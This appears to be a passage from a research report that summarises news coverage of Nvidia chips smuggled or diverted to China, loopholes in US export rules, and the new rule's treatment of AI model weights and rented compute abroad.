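- Mint's *Nvidia chip row* reports claims that intermediaries smuggled $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. At $30,000 a chip, that could be up to about 83,000 H100s, and probably fewer, since a server contains other expensive parts.
- Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, diverted Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.
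- Nvidia's advanced B300 chips turned up in a data centre that China Telecom uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.
- Chinese-owned companies outside China may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence for 18 months. BIS said in May that they needed one, and officials disagree about whether the gap ever existed, Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports.

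*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) mentions reports that the Commerce Department ignored smuggling, so the department itself may have been part of the problem. The evidence shows that even a physical product with few makers gets smuggled when buyers will pay enough and enforcement is weak. It doesn't establish whether the controls have failed, because it doesn't show how many chips China would have had without them.

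The rule also formally ended an earlier US control on the weights of some advanced AI models, which officials had never enforced. The US government now has detailed rules for chips in foreign data centres, but to control a model like Fable 5, it would probably have to send another letter to a single company. The chip limit is meant to hinder training, so a Chinese platform that only runs an open-weight model on 100 rented H100s in Malaysia would be well below it.
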